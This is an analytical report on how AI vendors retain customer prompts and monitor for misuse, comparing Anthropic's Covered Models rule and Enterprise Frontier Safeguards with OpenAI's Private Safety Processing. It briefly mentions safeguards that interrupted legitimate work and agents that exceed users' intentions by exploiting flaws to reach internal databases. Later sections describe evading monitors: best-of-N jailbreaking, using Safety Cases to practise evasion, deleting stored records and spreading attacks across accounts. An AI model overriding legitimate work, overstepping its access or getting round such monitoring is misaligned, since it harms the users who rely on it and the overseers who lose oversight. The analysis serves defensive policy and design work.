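Even when Claude Code runs through Bedrock, it contacts Anthropic before fetching a web page, to check the site against a blocklist. According to Anthropic's terms of May 2026, the check sends only the site's hostname, not the full address or the page. But the hostname of an internal test server, for example, could reveal the name of an unannounced project. Employers can turn the check off.

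A tool maker may also need the model vendor's permission to offer ZDR. Anthropic lets the makers of certain products built on Claude offer ZDR with its Fable models to their eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The employer then depends on the tool maker's agreement with Anthropic as well as its own agreement with the tool maker.

### What an investigator has after a flag

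These arrangements leave the vendor's investigator with very different evidence when a classifier flags an account. The table describes that evidence, excluding anything the law requires the vendor to keep.

| Arrangement | Evidence the vendor holds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard terms | Full text of the flagged chat for up to two years, its scores for up to seven, and other recent traffic |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Classifier results and, if Anthropic chooses to keep it, the text of the flagged session |
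| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) | A report without prompts or responses |
| OpenAI, 30-day logs | Full text and classifier outputs |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | Classifier outputs and other metadata |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | A narrow safety signal |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted text that software can check but staff can't read |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Full text of flagged content |
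| Amazon Bedrock, zero-retention mode | No stored prompts or outputs |

An investigator who has the full text can see which systems the user was attacking, what they took and whether they appeared to have permission. A score gives only the classifier's rating of how suspicious the traffic was. A category, such as attempted password theft, helps the investigator decide how urgent the case is but doesn't identify a victim. A vendor that has only a score or a category can suspend the account or contact the customer, but it would have trouble warning affected organisations. Anthropic gave such warnings after the 2025 espionage campaign.

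Under EFS, Anthropic's form of customer-held monitoring, the customer's security team can fill this gap. Pogorelec reports that the team receives a "Safety Case" about the suspected threat and can import it into its usual security software, while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read them. OpenAI's PSP is similar. Axios describes its output as a narrowly defined signal that doesn't expose the underlying prompts or responses.

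It is less clear whether Anthropic could retain an EFS customer's flagged text. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain copies once the data reaches the customer's storage. But Anthropic's documentation lists EFS as a form of ZDR, and the two-year exception for flagged content applies "even with ZDR". An EFS customer should ask Anthropic to state in writing whether the exception applies to them.

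The missing text can also hurt an innocent developer. A developer who wants to show that a flagged session was an authorised test needs the conversation, but the vendor may have only a score. The only record might then be the transcript that Claude Code keeps on the developer's machine for 30 days. An employer that deletes these transcripts sooner reduces the risk of theft but destroys evidence that could clear its staff.

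The difference between Anthropic's ZDR and OpenAI's is especially important for security teams. Under Anthropic's, a flagged session may be available to an investigator immediately. Under OpenAI's, the company must notify the customer and then move it to another arrangement before storing and reading flagged text. OpenAI's approach protects legitimate security research better, but if the customer itself is behind the misuse, the notice warns it to stop or move elsewhere. If a thief is using the customer's key, the notice helps by alerting the owner.

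### Can a vendor withdraw ZDR?

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right, in some circumstances, to retain data from customers who have zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI may make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers if it gives them advance written notice. It may impose Safety Retention only if it considers the change reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its terms set no comparable condition for Private Retention.

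The terms also don't say how far in advance the notice must come. One day's notice would satisfy the words "in advance" but leave a large company too little time to move its developers to another model. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to share updates early and give customers "the time and support" they need to plan ahead, but a customer couldn't easily enforce that promise.

Anthropic's Covered Models policy is even more open-ended. The company has temporarily allowed eligible customers to use its Fable models with ZDR, but it may "modify or withdraw" this arrangement, including in response to misuse, and the policy gives no notice period. When Anthropic designates a new Covered Model, the 30-day rule takes effect for that model on every platform that offers it. Customers with ZDR can avoid storage by staying on earlier Claude models under their existing agreements, but they may have to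 give up the best model.

A negotiated contract can improve on these public terms. A customer could ask for a fixed number of days' notice of changes, and for a guarantee that the vendor will reject requests instead of storing them if the customer hasn't accepted a change. That guarantee is realistic because some systems already work this way. For example, Anthropic's API returns an error if an organisation without the required retention setting tries to use Claude Fable 5.

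### Contracts, system design and outside audits

A contract gives the customer a legal claim if the vendor breaks its promise, but it doesn't stop the vendor from storing something by mistake. The customer may never find out, because the copy would be on the vendor's servers. Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) for its API also depends on the customer avoiding the features that store data.

System design can prevent some of these mistakes. AWS blocks a request if the customer has chosen zero retention and the model requires storage. A company can also set a central policy that prevents its teams from choosing any other mode. When ZDR is on for Claude Code under the Enterprise plan, Anthropic's servers disable features that need stored prompts, regardless of what the developer's screen shows. Anthropic therefore enforces ZDR more strictly in this product than in another.

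Customers can test these blocks themselves by sending a harmless request to a model that requires retention and checking that the request fails. This would show that the block works, but not whether the vendor keeps copies of the requests it accepts.

Customer-held encryption keys provide further evidence. Anthropic lets eligible organisations encrypt certain data, such as chats, projects and files, with a key in their own cloud account. The cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key, and the customer can read the log. A customer who noticed heavy use of the key on a day when no developer was working could ask why. But the log wouldn't show what a person did with the text after decryption.

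Anthropic says reviewers can't suppress or alter the log of their access to Covered Model data. This protects against dishonest staff, but customers can't verify Anthropic's own conduct unless they can see the log. Only eligible organisations can add audit logs that show them this access.

An outside auditor can check things that customers can't, such as whether deletion jobs ran on time and whether backups contained prompts that should have been deleted. But a general security certificate may show that a vendor controls access to its servers without testing zero data retention (ZDR) at all. Customers should ask whether the auditor searched for stored content from ZDR accounts, which products and dates the search covered, and whether it included the exceptions for flagged sessions.

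## What happened when Anthropic made retention compulsory?

Anthropic has already used its power to limit zero data retention (ZDR). On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required customers to let it store every prompt and output for 30 days, even if they had ZDR agreements. Twelve weeks later it offered eligible customers a way around the rule. The episode is the best available test of how much retention companies will accept to get a better model.

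### The rule and the promises that came with it

The rule applies to Anthropic's Covered Models. The first two were Fable 5, which is on general sale, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Most customers noticed little, because Anthropic already stored their traffic. The rule mattered to organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If a company had negotiated a ZDR agreement, the agreement no longer covered traffic it sent to the new models, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

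Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to attacks that show up only across many requests, such as the espionage and extortion campaigns described earlier. It also cited best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. The jailbreaking example does little to justify 30 days of storage, because the variations would probably arrive close together and a much shorter record could reveal them. A slow espionage campaign is a better reason to keep text for weeks.

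In return, Anthropic promised to use the stored data only for safety, to log every human access and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Eligible organisations could also add their own encryption keys and audit logs. A white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, described the threats to the stored data and the controls on it. According to Forrester, it also explained when Anthropic keeps data for longer than 30 days. Anthropic's help page pointed to the white paper in July but no longer did in December.

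By 26 July, Anthropic had also loosened the wording of its help page's promises about access in three places. A forum user preserved the original page (lebovic, in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*).

| | Wording on 9 June | Wording by 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled access path, "for example" after a flag for potential harm |
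| What reviewers can do with it | Their tools prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention of this |
| What Anthropic may keep after 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires it to keep |

The last change matters most for source code. Under the June wording, someone had to be investigating before Anthropic kept a session for longer, but since July an automated flag is enough, even a false positive. Anthropic may only have been describing its existing practice more accurately. Its page on Covered Models still refers to a "safety investigation", so a customer can't tell from the two pages which condition applies.

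Early on, a commenter on lebovic's post pointed out that retaining "all traffic" from a coding agent means retaining basically the entire codebase its user works on.

### Who stayed away

Microsoft was the most prominent company to hold back. It quickly offered Fable 5 to its GitHub Copilot and Foundry customers, but the model was missing from the version of Copilot that its own employees use, according to The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, which relied on unnamed sources. Employees could still use every other Claude model because those ran under ZDR. Reuters, citing the same report, wrote that Microsoft had told staff its lawyers were evaluating the new retention terms, and that the concerns centred on customer data and confidential information. These reports describe a legal review in the first days after launch, not a permanent ban.

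The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5. The tests include private questions that are useful only while AI developers haven't seen them. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*).

The number of ordinary businesses that refused is less clear. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many did, but gives no number. Anthropic acknowledged in September that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with retention. One customer that helped design the replacement said it could now use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it previously couldn't. This suggests that some firms avoided using Fable for certain work instead of rejecting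 it altogether.

The difficulties were partly contractual. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explains that companies using Claude through Amazon had to treat Anthropic as a new sub-processor, which meant amending contracts and reviewing the legal basis for each use. On Reddit, one healthcare user asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a supplier may handle patient data; the user's company had one only with Amazon. A German user, also on Reddit, called the rule "a deal breaker". These comments illustrate the objections but don't show how common they were.

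In June, Anthropic's help page carried endorsements of the rule from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's transparency about how it handles and retains data.

Low use of Fable 5 in its first months would not measure objections to retention alone, because other problems also kept customers away. On 12 June, three days after launch, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US export-control directive. Customers also disliked the model's safeguards, which sometimes interrupted legitimate work. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that these interruptions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

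### Did data on Amazon Bedrock leave Amazon?

Many companies had chosen Amazon Bedrock so that the maker of a model would never see their prompts. When Fable 5 launched there, customers had to turn on the setting "provider_data_share", the only one available for the model. Amazon warned that once they did, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock, its neutrality between companies and model makers. He also criticised the launch because the setting became available the same minute as the models, security teams got no advance notice, and Amazon explained how to block it only in a subsection of its documentation. Changes to the setting appeared in a different activity log from ordinary Bedrock events, so a security team watching the usual log could have missed a developer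 turning it on.

By 26 July, however, Anthropic's help page stated that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS". Anthropic's developer documentation repeated this in December.

There are two plausible explanations. Amazon may have changed the system after June, perhaps while the models were unavailable. Or Amazon may have been warning that Anthropic could get access to the data, while Anthropic was describing where the data is stored. An Anthropic reviewer in California can read text stored on an Amazon server in Frankfurt, so a customer has to ask who can open the text as well as where it is stored.

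The arrangement announced in November is clearer. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's form of customer-held monitoring, Amazon itself runs the safeguards for Bedrock and the whole data flow stays within its environment, according to Pogorelec.

### What Anthropic conceded in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, defended the rule and acknowledged its drawbacks. Axios quotes the company's prediction that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also expected "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

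A second argument in the risk report received less attention. An attacker who steals a customer's account or key may use it against that customer's own systems, employees or data. Anthropic reported seeing such attacks and catching several only by looking across many requests over time (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). This supports storing records more directly than the published hacking cases do. But without details of the attacks, outsiders can't judge whether catching them required 30 days of full text or only a few days of metadata.

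The argument also gives customers their own reason to want monitoring, since they would be the victims. That doesn't mean Anthropic has to hold the records, and many of the customers who objected already monitored their own staff and systems.

The retention rule protects Anthropic's own product as well as the public. The company's risk report lists limits on ZDR among the measures that make it harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

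Five days later, on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), its system for automated checks across interactions. OpenAI named no competitor, but wrote that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. The Next Web reports that the Wall Street Journal interpreted the announcement as an attempt to win over unhappy Anthropic customers.

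The early testers of PSP, an alternative to retention, included Microsoft, which had kept Fable 5 from its staff, and Databricks, whose security chief had endorsed Anthropic's retention rule in June. Databricks may have wanted both retention and PSP.

OpenAI was still testing this alternative. In August, it promised to keep ZDR but admitted that its existing checks could miss serious misuse.

### The change of course

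The next day, 20 August, Reuters reported that Anthropic would change its policy to let companies keep the required data in their own cloud storage, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026). Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced EFS together with Fable 5.1. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR.

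Anthropic was working on this plan before OpenAI's announcement. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had already spent months helping to design it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said these talks took hundreds of hours (TechFeed, summarising a CNBC report). OpenAI may still have affected when Anthropic announced the plan, and perhaps its decision to allow ZDR in the meantime.

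Customers objected to the original rule because adding a company that stores their data meant notifying their own clients and updating contracts. Many also had to follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents, so an Anthropic employee couldn't review it even if Anthropic carefully logged the access. Factory, which builds AI tools for software development, described its customers' code and data as some of their most valuable intellectual property.

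Stripe, which had praised the June rule, now welcomed the chance to keep conversation logs in its own Amazon account. A company can support monitoring and still prefer to hold the records itself, and EFS is meant to allow both.

EFS entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026), published on the 23rd. It works with Anthropic's platform and with Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic had promised support for Microsoft Foundry but had not yet added it.

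### What Anthropic still keeps by default

The default retention period for Covered Models, at least 30 days, has not changed since June. The table gives the terms as of early December 2026 and omits the exceptions for flagged content and legal duties.

| Model and arrangement | Prompts and outputs kept by Anthropic or the cloud provider |
|---|---|
| Covered Model, standard terms | At least 30 days |
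| Covered Model, existing ZDR agreement only | None, because requests fail until the customer turns on 30-day retention |
| Covered Model, temporary ZDR | None |
| Covered Model, EFS | None once the records reach the customer's storage |
| Other Claude model, standard terms | Up to 30 days |
| Other Claude model, ZDR | None |

A customer can turn on retention for a single workspace (a separate area within its account) and keep ZDR in the others. A company could therefore use Fable for a public website and an older model for its most secret algorithm. This works only if developers know which workspace they are in.

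Anthropic or the cloud provider decides which customers are eligible for the temporary arrangement. Those customers may use it only for their own internal business applications, unless they are using a product whose maker has separate terms with Anthropic.

Anthropic's documentation now calls the original arrangement "Legacy" ZDR, and the Covered Models page describes the temporary option as a transition to EFS. Both suggest that Anthropic expects customers who want its best models to accept some form of monitoring across requests. Popular AI points out that where a mandatory copy is stored is a separate question from whether one must exist. Anthropic has given way on where the copy is stored but, apart from the temporary exception, still requires one.

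### Did competition weaken a safeguard or improve it?

One interpretation is that commercial pressure led Anthropic to relax a safeguard it considered essential. The company had predicted that the rule would hurt its business if competitors didn't follow, and OpenAI didn't. Within weeks, Anthropic was offering ZDR on the same models, almost twelve weeks before its replacement entered public beta. Customers with the temporary arrangement gained access to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, on the same terms. Axios noted that, at the time of the September change, many expected Anthropic to file for a stock-market listing that month, which would have made losing large customers especially awkward.

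The other interpretation is that customers' refusals led to a better design. A safeguard can detect misuse only in traffic that passes through it, so a somewhat weaker monitor can protect more people if more companies use it. Suppose, hypothetically, that compulsory retention detects 80% of serious misuse but only 40% of companies with ZDR accept it. If misuse is spread evenly among those companies, the vendor detects 32% of it. If 90% would accept customer-held monitoring, that system would detect more misuse overall as long as it caught more than about 36% of the misuse in the traffic it monitored.

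The benefit of the strict rule depends on what the companies that refuse it do instead. If they stay on an older Claude model, they go without the abilities that worried Anthropic, so the lack of monitoring matters less. If they switch to an equally capable model that nobody monitors across requests, the rule doesn't protect anyone from misuse of those companies' accounts.

The evidence favours the second interpretation for EFS and the first for the temporary ZDR. Customers had worked on EFS for months, and it preserves the monitoring across requests that Anthropic wanted, although the company has yet to show that EFS detects as much. The temporary arrangement preserved none of it. Anthropic could have kept the June rule until EFS was ready, and the most likely reason it didn't is that customers were unwilling to wait.

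The added risk was probably modest, since Anthropic chose these customers and still checked each request. But attackers could still have used stolen keys, and during those weeks Anthropic had given up the records it says it had used to catch several such attacks.

### Where customers can go instead

The easiest alternative is a Claude model that isn't on the Covered list, such as Claude Opus 5, released in July. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest result at the time, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also gives verified scores on the kind of non-public questions that the foundation had kept from Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* ranks it well ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but reports a statistical tie between the two on a private test of puzzle games. Neither test measures programming, but from July a company that insisted on ZDR could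 use a very strong Anthropic model without accepting the retention rule.

Anthropic designates models based on risky abilities such as hacking, not general intelligence, so it may have good reason not to designate Opus 5. But for a customer whose work has nothing to do with security, the better model may be the one with no retention requirement.

A company can also move to a competitor such as OpenAI. But OpenAI is adding its own monitoring across interactions, so a customer who leaves Anthropic to avoid such monitoring may be subject to it there too.

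The third option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If a company runs the model on its own servers, its code never reaches a vendor that could store it, read it or hand it to a court. The company loses this protection if it rents the model from a hosting service, which receives the code just as Anthropic would. The Next Web reports that some European start-ups now sell companies control over their own AI, but it gives no figures for how many customers have switched because of retention.

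In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. By this measure, Ergo is roughly as capable as the leading closed models were when Fable 5 came out, and Kimi is well past that point. A company that refused Fable 5 in June could now run a comparable model for general work on its own machines.

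The gap is wider in hacking, the retention rule's main concern. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) puts it at six to seven months, so October's open models were at the level closed models had reached two or three months before Fable 5's release. An opinion published on ai.rud.is, without test results, is that the open model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5.

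If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, an attacker will be able to download a model with roughly Fable 5's hacking ability around the turn of the year and run it where no vendor can monitor it. Retention will still help Anthropic protect its customers from stolen keys, but it can keep a given level of hacking ability under watch only until open models reach that level.

A company that hosts its own model also takes over the vendor's safety work. It has to detect for itself when an intruder is using the model or when an agent breaks into an off-limits system. A large bank may already have the staff for this, but a small software company may protect its code from a vendor's reviewers and have nobody watching for an attack.

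## Can a vendor look for misuse in records that the customer holds?

A vendor can look for misuse in records that the customer holds if the customer lets the vendor's software read them. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) both work this way. A company's sessions stay in storage that the company controls, and automated systems scan them for patterns across requests. This should work well against a thief with a stolen key, because the key's owner also wants to stop the thief. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the customer then holds the evidence and gets the warning. Much then depends on what the vendor learns. OpenAI receives a short alert and can act on it, while Anthropic has not made clear what it receives.

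### From a request to an alert

Suppose the company with the login bug uses EFS. The developer's request reaches the vendor's servers, which decrypt it, check it with the usual safety classifiers and run the model. The prompt and output then go to a storage account that the company rents from Amazon or Google. Anthropic calls these records "Sealed Safety Data". Judging by Pogorelec's account, Anthropic or its cloud partner holds the text briefly and deletes it after the transfer.

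Automated systems then scan what Anthropic calls "a rolling window of traffic", in which new records replace old ones. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also catch AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. When the systems find a worrying pattern, they write a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from the customer's storage or through an API. The report contains no prompts or responses, but the team can look those up in its own records.

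PSP follows similar steps, but the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account.

| | EFS | Zero data retention (ZDR) with PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | The customer's Amazon or Google storage | Storage the customer controls |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The customer | Presumably the customer, who controls the encrypted storage |
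| What reads the records | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case | The full alert |
| What the vendor's staff receive | Unclear | The alert's category and severity |
| Who can act on the alert | The customer; Anthropic's role is unclear | The customer and OpenAI |
| Status in early December 2026 | Public beta | Rolling out since September |

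Where the scanning software runs depends on how the customer buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards in its own environment. In its billing terms, Anthropic warns customers who buy directly from it that the cloud provider may charge for "data egress", which means moving data out of the storage account. This suggests that the software sometimes runs elsewhere and fetches a copy of the records.

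Neither company gave the length of the window when it announced its system. The most likely length for EFS is 30 days, because EFS replaces a 30-day retention rule. The longer the window, the slower an attack can be and still show up as a pattern. If an attacker takes one step every ten days, a 30-day window contains at least three steps, but a seven-day window never contains more than one.

### What customers can use so far

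PSP began rolling out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI now lists ZDR with PSP among its standard arrangements and refers customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper for details. The arrangement covers business and API customers but not people with consumer ChatGPT accounts, who never had ZDR.

OpenAI's second version of PSP keeps the records on OpenAI's servers. In August, OpenAI said it was developing this version with encryption keys that the customer controls, and that its own staff would have no copy of them. OpenAI's current description of Private Retention with PSP mentions no customer keys and makes an exception for legally required human review. If only the customer could decrypt the records, OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry out such a review, so the exception suggests that OpenAI may have another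 way to decrypt them. A company in this arrangement may want to ask who can decrypt its records.

Whether EFS covers a coding team may also depend on how the team buys its assistant. In September, Anthropic said EFS would support Claude Code and Claude Enterprise. Pogorelec lists Anthropic's developer platform and the Amazon and Google clouds among the platforms in the November beta. Claude Code can run through any of these, but the beta may not cover companies that get it with an Enterprise subscription.

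EFS also has three parts that customers switch on separately: their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A company could therefore move its records to its own cloud account and still allow Anthropic's staff to review them. To exclude those reviewers, it has to make sure that human review is off.

Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service rejects new jobs, and its service for hosting agents doesn't run sessions. A customer that uses its own encryption key also loses structured outputs on Covered Models. This feature forces the model's reply into a fixed format that other software can use more easily. Anthropic normally caches the format specifications for up to 24 hours, so it may have turned the feature off because the customer's key doesn't protect that cache. The restrictions may annoy teams that rely on these features, but a rejected batch job is safer than one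 that runs and leaves code in Anthropic's storage, as can happen under the older form of zero data retention (ZDR).

### What does Anthropic learn from a flag?

Anthropic wrote in September that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there". If the flags go nowhere else, Anthropic's staff would never learn that a customer's sessions looked like an attack.

Other details suggest that Anthropic learns more. Anthropic keeps classifier results even from ZDR customers, and it treats EFS as a form of ZDR. But those results might come only from checks on single requests, not from scans of the customer's storage. Customers can also fetch Safety Cases through an API. If Anthropic runs that API, its servers must at least pass the reports along, though an employee might not read them.

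Most likely, Anthropic's systems register that a flag exists, and Anthropic could act on it without reading the conversation. The company could confirm or deny this with one sentence in its documentation. Until it does, customers can't know whether a Safety Case could lead Anthropic to suspend their account, and outsiders can't know whether EFS protects anyone from a malicious customer.

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said the vendors disagreed about how much raw content they need besides the signals. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert (CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026)). About a week later, Anthropic announced EFS, under which the customer holds the case, as in OpenAI's approach. Judging by what the two companies have published,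 OpenAI has kept a clearer role for itself than Anthropic has.

### When a thief uses a customer's key

Suppose a thief steals a payroll company's API key and uses it to test passwords at a hospital. No single request is alarming enough for a classifier to block. At 11 p.m. on a Friday, the monitoring software flags the key as possibly stolen because the requests look nothing like the account's usual work.

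Under EFS, the payroll company's security team receives a Safety Case. The team opens the stored prompts, sees that no employee wrote them and cancels the key. It can also find the hospital's name in the text and warn the hospital. In some ways, the team is better placed than a vendor's reviewer, because it can ask colleagues whether the company had taken on the hospital as a client, while the reviewer would have to guess.

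This works only if someone reads the alert. If the team doesn't see it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief has had 58 more hours, and one of the ShinyHunters breaches described earlier took about three hours. Anthropic's checks on single requests would still run over the weekend, but in this example they had already let the thief's requests through.

Under PSP, OpenAI also learns the alert's category and severity, so it could suspend the key on Friday night without seeing the evidence. If the payroll company had just won a contract to test the hospital's security, OpenAI would interrupt legitimate work for a weekend. The company could appeal, and OpenAI lets customers share information to clarify what they were doing.

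A contract could combine the advantages of both systems. It could provide that if nobody answers a severe alert within, say, 30 minutes, the vendor may suspend the one key involved and leave the rest of the account working. The vendor would need to receive some signal, but not the text.

### When the customer is the attacker

Suppose a criminal group sets up a security consultancy, passes the vendor's checks and uses its own account to break into companies. Each session looks like part of a paid test. Over two weeks, the monitoring software detects that the supposed tests keep ending in bulk data theft and flags the account.

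Under EFS, the Safety Case goes to the criminals. They won't investigate it, but they will learn what the software flagged. They could then change their methods and wait to see whether another case appears, using the safeguard to practise evasion. If Anthropic receives no signal of its own, the scan across sessions protects nobody. Anthropic could still catch the group through its checks on single requests or a tip from a victim, but it could do that without EFS.

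Under PSP, the criminals receive the full alert too, but OpenAI knows that the account triggered a serious warning. It can suspend the account or ask for an explanation. The group might refuse to share its records, or send a forged contract and a few harmless prompts. OpenAI could move the group to Safety Retention, but the required written notice would give the group time to leave. OpenAI can't warn the victims, because their names are in text that its staff can't read.

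PSP can therefore stop further harm in this case if OpenAI is willing to suspend a paying customer based only on a category and a severity rating. It does much less to help the companies already attacked, because the customer holds the best evidence and has a strong incentive to delete it.

As explained earlier, criminals with their own approved business accounts are probably rare. A dishonest employee at an honest company is a more realistic threat, and customer-held monitoring suits that case well because alerts go to the company's security team. The monitoring fails if the employee works on that team or can delete the stored records. A company can reduce this risk by having one group read the alerts and another manage the storage.

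### The software still has to read the code

Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection" (Anthropic's announcement). But the software has to decrypt the text to detect anything in it. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, a guide to using customer-managed keys on Amazon's cloud, tells customers to create a key and "give Anthropic access to it".

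The vendor's systems can therefore still read the code when the customer holds the key, but the customer can see when those systems use the key and can cut them off. Cutting them off also stops the monitoring, and the vendor would presumably then withdraw the models that depend on it.

This matters most if someone breaks into the vendor's systems. An intruder who took control of the scanning software might be able to fetch everything in the customer's retention window. If that window were 30 days, the break-in would expose as much code as under the retention rule EFS replaces. The theft would still be harder than copying one central database, because the intruder would have to read from many customers' accounts, and the customers' own logs could reveal the access. EFS is thus better than storing code with the vendor, but it exposes more code than ordinary ZDR.

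Both vendors say that only software reads the records. Pogorelec reports that under EFS, Anthropic also doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. For now, customers mostly have to take these promises on trust.

Technical methods could provide stronger evidence. One is confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from the machine's operator. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can offer stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also acknowledges remaining difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem because the vendor will keep changing the scanner as attackers change their methods. A version that passes an inspection in January may differ from the one reading the customer's code in March, and a small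 change could make an alert reveal more text.

### Ignored alerts and altered records

A customer that controls the storage can also interfere with the monitoring. An administrator could erase incriminating sessions before the next scan, either deliberately or by accident, for example by setting the storage to delete everything after a day.

A vendor could detect altered or deleted records without keeping any of their text. When it writes a record, it could compute and keep a hash, a short string that would be different if even one character of the record changed, then check the record against the hash at each scan. A mismatch or a missing record would show that someone had tampered with the storage, but the vendor couldn't recover the original text. Anthropic already holds hashes briefly for a feature that diagnoses caching problems, and it considers that feature compatible with zero data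 retention (ZDR). The name "Sealed Safety Data" may refer to this kind of protection, or only to encryption.

The vendor could then refuse to serve its riskiest models to an account with missing records, much as Anthropic already rejects requests for Claude Fable 5 from workspaces without retention.

Ignored alerts are harder to deal with, because the vendor can't tell whether a silent customer has resolved a case or never opened it. Anthropic replies that many regulated customers asked to review cases themselves, with staff who already have the training and clearance. This is persuasive for a bank with a large security department, but a ten-person software company may have no one whose job includes reading Safety Cases.

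### Attacks spread across several customers

Storing each company's records separately makes it harder to notice one attacker using many companies' accounts. In the earlier calculation, one account in 100,000 was being misused and each suspicious request doubled the odds. If a thief steals keys from ten companies and sends two suspicious requests with each, the odds that any one account is being misused rise only fourfold, to 1 in 25,000, which is too low to justify an alarm. If the vendor could tell that the same person sent all 20 requests, the odds of misuse would be about 10 to 1 in favor.

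Attackers do spread their work in this way, as the distillation campaigns described earlier did over thousands of accounts.

A large company may have hundreds of accounts, and EFS could compare those. When Anthropic announced EFS, it didn't say whether the software would also compare the records of different companies. This is technically possible because the same software could run on each company's storage in turn, but it would have to retain some information from one company's records when it moved to the next. Many customers would object if that information included text.

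The vendors can still use metadata, such as network addresses and request timing, to detect that one person is using ten keys. OpenAI could also notice if ten customers triggered the same category of alert on the same night. But it couldn't tell from the category whether all ten alerts concerned the same hospital or the same piece of malware, which is what an investigator would most want to know.

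Anthropic could also lose training data for its classifiers, though this effect would be slower to appear. If criminals invent a new method and use it only through EFS accounts, Anthropic can't train a classifier on those conversations unless a customer decides to share them. But EFS would let Anthropic run a new classifier over the text in the window, which a system that keeps only scores would not.

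### What the customer pays

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store, write, read and move the data. For most companies, the bill should be small.

In Liu and colleagues' Copilot data, a session typically makes 15 calls of 68,000 tokens each, or about 4 MB if the system stores every request in full. A company with 1,000 developers, each running five sessions a day, would produce about 20 GB a day and hold about 600 GB in a 30-day window. At assumed prices of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for storage and 9 cents per gigabyte for moving data out, the company would pay about $14 a month for storage and $55 to have the whole archive read once. The heaviest sessions are far larger than the median, and the software may read each record many times, but even at 50 times this cost, the company would pay about $3,500 a month, or $3.50 per developer.

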